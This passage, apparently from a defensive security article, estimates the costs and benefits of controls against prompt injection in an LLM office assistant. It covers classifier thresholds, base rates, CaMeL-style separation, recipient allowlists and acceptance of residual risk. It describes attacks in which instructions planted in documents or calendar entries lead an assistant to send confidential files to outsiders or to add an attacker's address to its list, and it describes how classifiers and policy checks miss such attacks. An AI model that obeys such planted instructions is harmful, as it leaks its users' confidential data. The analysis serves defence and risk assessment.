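Here the threshold is 5/4,005, or about 1 in 800, so the firm should block many documents that are probably harmless. A classifier's score is usually not the probability that a document is an attack. If developers trained the classifier on equal numbers of attacks and ordinary documents, a score of 0.5 could correspond to a very small probability of attack in real traffic.

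The cost of a miss also depends on the other controls. If the action judge misses 66% of the transfers that follow a classifier miss, as it would at a correlation of 0.43, each missed instruction costs $26,400 instead of $4,000. With ten attacks a week, the total at a threshold of 0.5 rises to $13,700. At a threshold of 0.3, the total would be at most $11,000 even if the judge missed every transfer that reached it, so the firm should lower the threshold.

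This calculation assumes a fixed miss rate, but an attacker who has found a text that scores below 0.3 can reuse it at any of the three thresholds.

### When almost every alarm is false

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed how the rarity of attacks limits any detector. If b is the share of inputs that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

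bD / [bD + (1 − b)F]

If one request in 100,000 is an attack, and a classifier has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, about one alarm in 1,050 is real. Perfect detection would improve this only to one in 1,001. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, with detection still at 95%, would improve it to about one in 106.

Axelsson's example is a network of a few dozen workstations that records a million log entries a day, 20 of them from two attempted intrusions. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate must be as low as one in 100,000 for two-thirds of alarms to be real. Lowering detection to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, but keeping detection perfect and raising the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%.

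A person who investigates mostly false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. Axelsson cites research suggesting that most operators in power stations, paper mills and ships would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. He knew of no similar experiments in computer security. He also repeats old advice to burglars to test an alarm system during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

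Automatic blocking doesn't depend on anyone's patience, but it still has to save more money than it costs. At one real alarm in 1,050 and $5 per false alarm, catching one attack costs about $5,300. The office assistant's missed instructions cost only $4,000 each, so at that attack rate the classifier would cost more than it saved. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond. The earlier policy of banning a sender at the third alarm is a similar compromise.

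### What is another layer worth?

Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, put a price on three controls. Their test system answered questions with a small DeepSeek model, which could look up text in a collection of 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. They attacked it with Garak, an automated scanner, using five types of attack, and then repeated the attacks with each control in place:

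- Access control, which they simulated by making the personal data impossible to retrieve
- Redaction, in which a program finds and replaces names and other personal details before the model reads them
- An output filter, built with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which checks each answer against a policy

They turned the results into money in four steps:

1. Estimate the chance of success as (s + 1) / (n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n trials. This is the Bayesian mean under a uniform prior.
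2. Give each type of attack a lowest, most likely and highest loss, based on a published report on the cost of data breaches.
3. Simulate 10,000 attacks of each type, drawing a loss whenever an attack succeeds, and average the losses.
4. Divide the reduction in expected loss by the cost of the control to get the return on control.

They priced every control at $30,000.

| Type of attack | Assumed loss: lowest, most likely, highest | No control | Access control | Redaction | Output filter |
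|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of personal data | $5,000, $50,000, $500,000 | $181,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $180,000 |
| Instructions hidden in retrieved text | $1,000, $20,000, $200,000 | $73,000 | $9,000 | $73,000 | $73,000 |
| Direct prompt injection | $1,000, $10,000, $150,000 | $54,000 | under $1,000 | $54,000 | $54,000 |
| The other two types | up to $100,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
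| Total expected loss | | $314,000 | $19,000 | $134,000 | $312,000 |
| Return on control | | | 9.83 | 5.97 | 0.05 |

Redaction's return comes almost entirely from the assumed cost of leaked personal data. If those losses were a tenth as large, its return would fall from 5.97 to about 0.65, and redaction would cost more than it saved. Access control would still return about 4.5. The two controls are equally good at preventing leaks of personal data, so access control's lead comes from the injection tests. It is unclear why access control did so well on those tests. According to the method description, only the personal data became unavailable, but according to the discussion, the system also rejects or rewrites requests.

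The output filter did not reduce the number of successful attacks of any type, so its 0.05 is noise from the simulation. The test covered one configuration of one product, which checked only the final answer.

The scores are also based on one attack of each type a year, because they divide the loss per attack by an annual cost. With one attack of each type every ten years, access control would score 0.98 and redaction 0.6, so neither would pay for itself. Moulton and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that the controls would leave the system as useful as before. The system would be less useful to employees who need the personal data whenever the controls made that data unavailable.

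Ranking controls by ratio can also put the wrong one first. If access control cost $60,000 and redaction still cost $30,000, redaction would have the higher return, 5.97 against 4.9. But access control would save $235,000 after its cost, compared with $149,000 for redaction. A firm that can afford either should compare the net savings.

### Can a classifier be a security boundary?

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, software developer Simon Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and calls 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can write new texts needs about 14 of them for an even chance of getting past a classifier with a 5% miss rate. Willison's example is an agent that can read messages from strangers, open private data and publish what it writes. The office assistant likewise reads outsiders' documents,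 opens confidential files and sends files out.

David C of the NCSC, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, argues that designers should focus on deterministic safeguards that limit what a system can do. An LLM does not separate instructions from data, so the worst result of an injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. He recommends that an LLM's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The office assistant would then be unable to open confidential files while working on an outsider's document.

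Adam Shostack, who writes about threat modelling, agrees with the diagnosis. In *PHANTOM-B* (2026), he calls prompt injection currently unsolvable and says the best available defences for LLMs are "probabilistic, rather than reliable." His checklist covers whether a team controls which data an LLM can reach and where that data can go. He deliberately leaves mitigations out of it, so it doesn't cover what should replace a classifier.

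The case against fixed rules is that they can't judge meaning, they block legitimate work, and they have gaps of their own. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that some defences prevent an agent from doing tasks where the next step depends on what it reads, and that asking a person to step in makes the agent less autonomous. Learned defences have drawbacks too. Of the 41 works in the survey, 33 add computation, and 18 of those rely heavily on another LLM.

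*INFUSE* (2026) provides evidence against fixed rules. It tested two rule-based controls on agents that run commands, one modeled on the CaMeL design and the other on the Progent system. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and the Progent-based control cut the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of four models. A model trained to resist injected instructions did measurably better than its ordinary counterpart. But the researchers tested their own adaptations of both controls and caution that the results may not apply to other versions.

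### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL in 2025 as a way to protect an agent without having to recognise attacks. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it divides the work:

1. A privileged LLM reads only the user's request and writes a short program that carries it out.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted document, a quarantined LLM reads the document and returns a value. This LLM cannot use any tools.
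4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from, and checks a security policy before each tool call.

If the user asks for a summary of a document, the program has no step that sends a file, and an instruction in the document cannot add one. Such an instruction can still change a value, such as the address in a message the user asked to send. The policy check is meant for these cases. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what the check can block.

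*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how the separation affects task completion when several agents work together. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the program was already fixed when a tool's output showed that another step was needed. The tests used no security policies, so these figures do not include the effect of policy checks.

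In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured that loss on simulated banking tasks. With its policy checks off, CaMeL completed 67% of tasks with one model and 71% with another. With the checks on, it completed 37.5% with either model. There were only 16 different tasks, so the 95% interval around 37.5% extends about 27 points each way. The two losses come from different tests, so an analyst should not add them.

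The policies block legitimate tasks that resemble attacks. For example, if a user asks the agent to read a bill and pay it, an untrusted document decides where the money goes. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori whose program can explicitly mark an untrusted value as trusted, which they call endorsement. With its checks always on, Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs.

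Both successful attacks replaced a file that the user had told the agent to follow when making a payment. The data's origin does not distinguish a false payment request from a real one, so a person or a classifier has to judge whether the request looks genuine. Garby and colleagues note that several other systems have failed on similar cases, and they regard such cases as the limit of defences that track where data came from.

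They also classified the 144 pairs of task and attack in the banking test. In 97 of them, the attack required a tool that the program for the user's task would never call, so separating planning from reading was generally enough to stop it. The security policies and labels mattered mainly for the other 47. A firm could sort its own tasks the same way and accept the drawbacks of strict policies only where they are necessary.

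CaMeL's fixed rules also have gaps. Garby and colleagues found that its interpreter can lose track of a value's origin in some programs, and that repeated retries can leak secret information one bit at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the protection can fail when one protected agent passes untrusted text to another, because the second agent treats the message as a trusted request. They fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, which lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points on average. In tests on a fixed set of attacks, 12.9% succeeded with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with separate channels.

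Those averages combine models with very different results. Without any protection, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. For a firm using GPT-5.5, adding CaMeL would have meant fewer completed tasks and no measured gain in security. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed, so their result does not show that GPT-5.5 is safe without such protection.

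The evidence supports Willison and David C on where the boundary should be, because engineers can trace and repair gaps like CaMeL's, unlike a classifier's misses. Classifiers are still useful inside that boundary for decisions about meaning that no rule can make. Rules and classifiers can also complement each other, as Yang's tests of rules and judges suggested.

### The office assistant with a recipient list

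Suppose the firm allows the assistant to send files only to addresses on a list of employees and approved partners. The classifier, the model and the judge can all still fail, but the file no longer reaches a stranger. The top event now also requires at least one of these:

- The attacker controls a listed address, for example through a stolen account or an expired domain.
- Someone adds the attacker's address to the list.
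- The assistant can send data by a route that the list does not cover.
- A bug lets a transfer through to an unlisted address.
- A listed recipient passes the file on to the attacker.

These five events are the inputs to an OR gate, and R is its output. S, M and J again stand for the failures of the classifier, the model and the judge. With R included, the document route changes from {S, M, J} to {S, M, J, R}, and the calendar route changes from {M, J} to {M, J, R}. Replacing R with each of the five events in turn gives the full cut sets.

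Unlike the other events, R usually doesn't vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose attackers plant instructions in 500 documents and 50 calendar entries a year, and there is a 2% chance that the list has an opening they can use that year. If the attempts are otherwise independent, the list reduces the chance of at least one leak in the year from about 78% to 1.6%. Ten times as many attempts would make a leak almost certain without the list, but with it the chance could not exceed 2%. An attacker who looks for an opening could raise that limit.

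The 2% is a judgement, but the firm can investigate it by checking who controls each listed domain, who can edit the list, and how else data could get out. If the assistant can edit the list, a planted instruction could get it to add the attacker's address, making the restriction much less effective.

### Limiting the damage

The firm can also make each leak less harmful without lowering any miss rate. It could give the assistant access only to files an employee has selected for the current task, limit how many files the assistant can send in a day, or hold outgoing files for an hour so that someone can cancel them.

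The table compares the options, assuming 500 attempts a year through documents, 50 a year through the calendar, and a loss of $200,000 per leak. The staff costs are invented and cover false alarms and extra work over 50 weeks.

| Change | Expected leaks a year | Expected loss | Extra staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 | 1.2 | $240,000 | $125,000 |
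| Add a second text classifier for documents, with independent misses | 1.05 | $210,000 | $25,000 |
| Add the same classifier, with misses correlated at 0.43 | 1.33 | $266,000 | $25,000 |
| Scan calendar entries with the existing classifier | 0.55 | $110,000 | $2,500 |
| Introduce a recipient list | 0.03 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Limit file access, so that a leak costs $50,000 | 1.5 | $75,000 | $25,000 |

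The second classifier could save $90,000 a year or only $34,000, depending on a correlation that the firm has to measure. The recipient list saves far more either way. The list would be less attractive if the assistant's main job were to write to new customers, because employees would then have to approve most of its messages.

The savings from separate controls cannot simply be added together. Once the list is in place, limiting file access reduces the expected loss only from $6,000 to $1,500, which would not justify $25,000 of staff time. But if the chance of an opening in the list were 20% instead of 2%, limiting access would save $45,000 and be worth its cost. The firm should therefore recalculate the value of the remaining options after each change, and check how much those values depend on uncertain estimates for the controls it already has.

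### Stating and accepting the residual risk

After choosing its controls, the firm has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. David C points out that the people who own that risk need to know about it. The owner should be someone who can pay for more protection or switch the assistant off, not the analyst who made the estimate.

An entry for the assistant with the recipient list could look like this:

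| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A confidential file reaches an outsider |
| Estimated annual loss | Median $6,000, mean $16,000, 90% range $600 to $58,000 |
| Main assumptions | 550 attempts a year; 2% chance that the list has an opening; $200,000 per leak |
| Limit set in advance | Mean loss of no more than $50,000 a year |
| Owner | Operations director, who can suspend the assistant |
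| Accepted until | 1 April 2027 |
| Events that trigger a new analysis | A leak, a new model, a new route for sending data, a change in who can edit the list, or three blocked attacks in a quarter |

The range assumes that the chance of an opening and the number of leaks that would occur without the list could each be wrong by a factor of 5, and that these errors are independent. The firm should compare the mean, not the median, with its limit.

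The number of attempts is the weakest input. *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, notes that guidance asks people to estimate the likelihood of an attacker's actions when they may have no way to do so. The firm can partly avoid this problem by stating how far off its guess could be without changing the decision. Here, the mean loss would stay below $50,000 until attackers tried about three times as often as assumed.

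The list also lets the firm check its estimate. Each time it stops a transfer that a planted instruction caused, an attack has already got past the model and the judge. The tree predicts about 1.5 such transfers a year. If that were right and they occurred independently, the probability of three or more in one quarter would be below 1%. If the firm sees that many, it should assume that attackers are more numerous or more capable than it thought. David C similarly recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers will probably need to refine their methods.

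The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a similar decision for developers of the most capable models. Its chapter on safety and security covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from such models. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, which they may express as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. They also define criteria for an acceptable risk, usually measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and apply them with a safety margin for uncertainty, including uncertainty about how well the safeguards work. If the risk is not acceptable, they agree not to go ahead with the model until they have reduced it. The Code sets no numerical limit, so each developer has to propose and justify its own.
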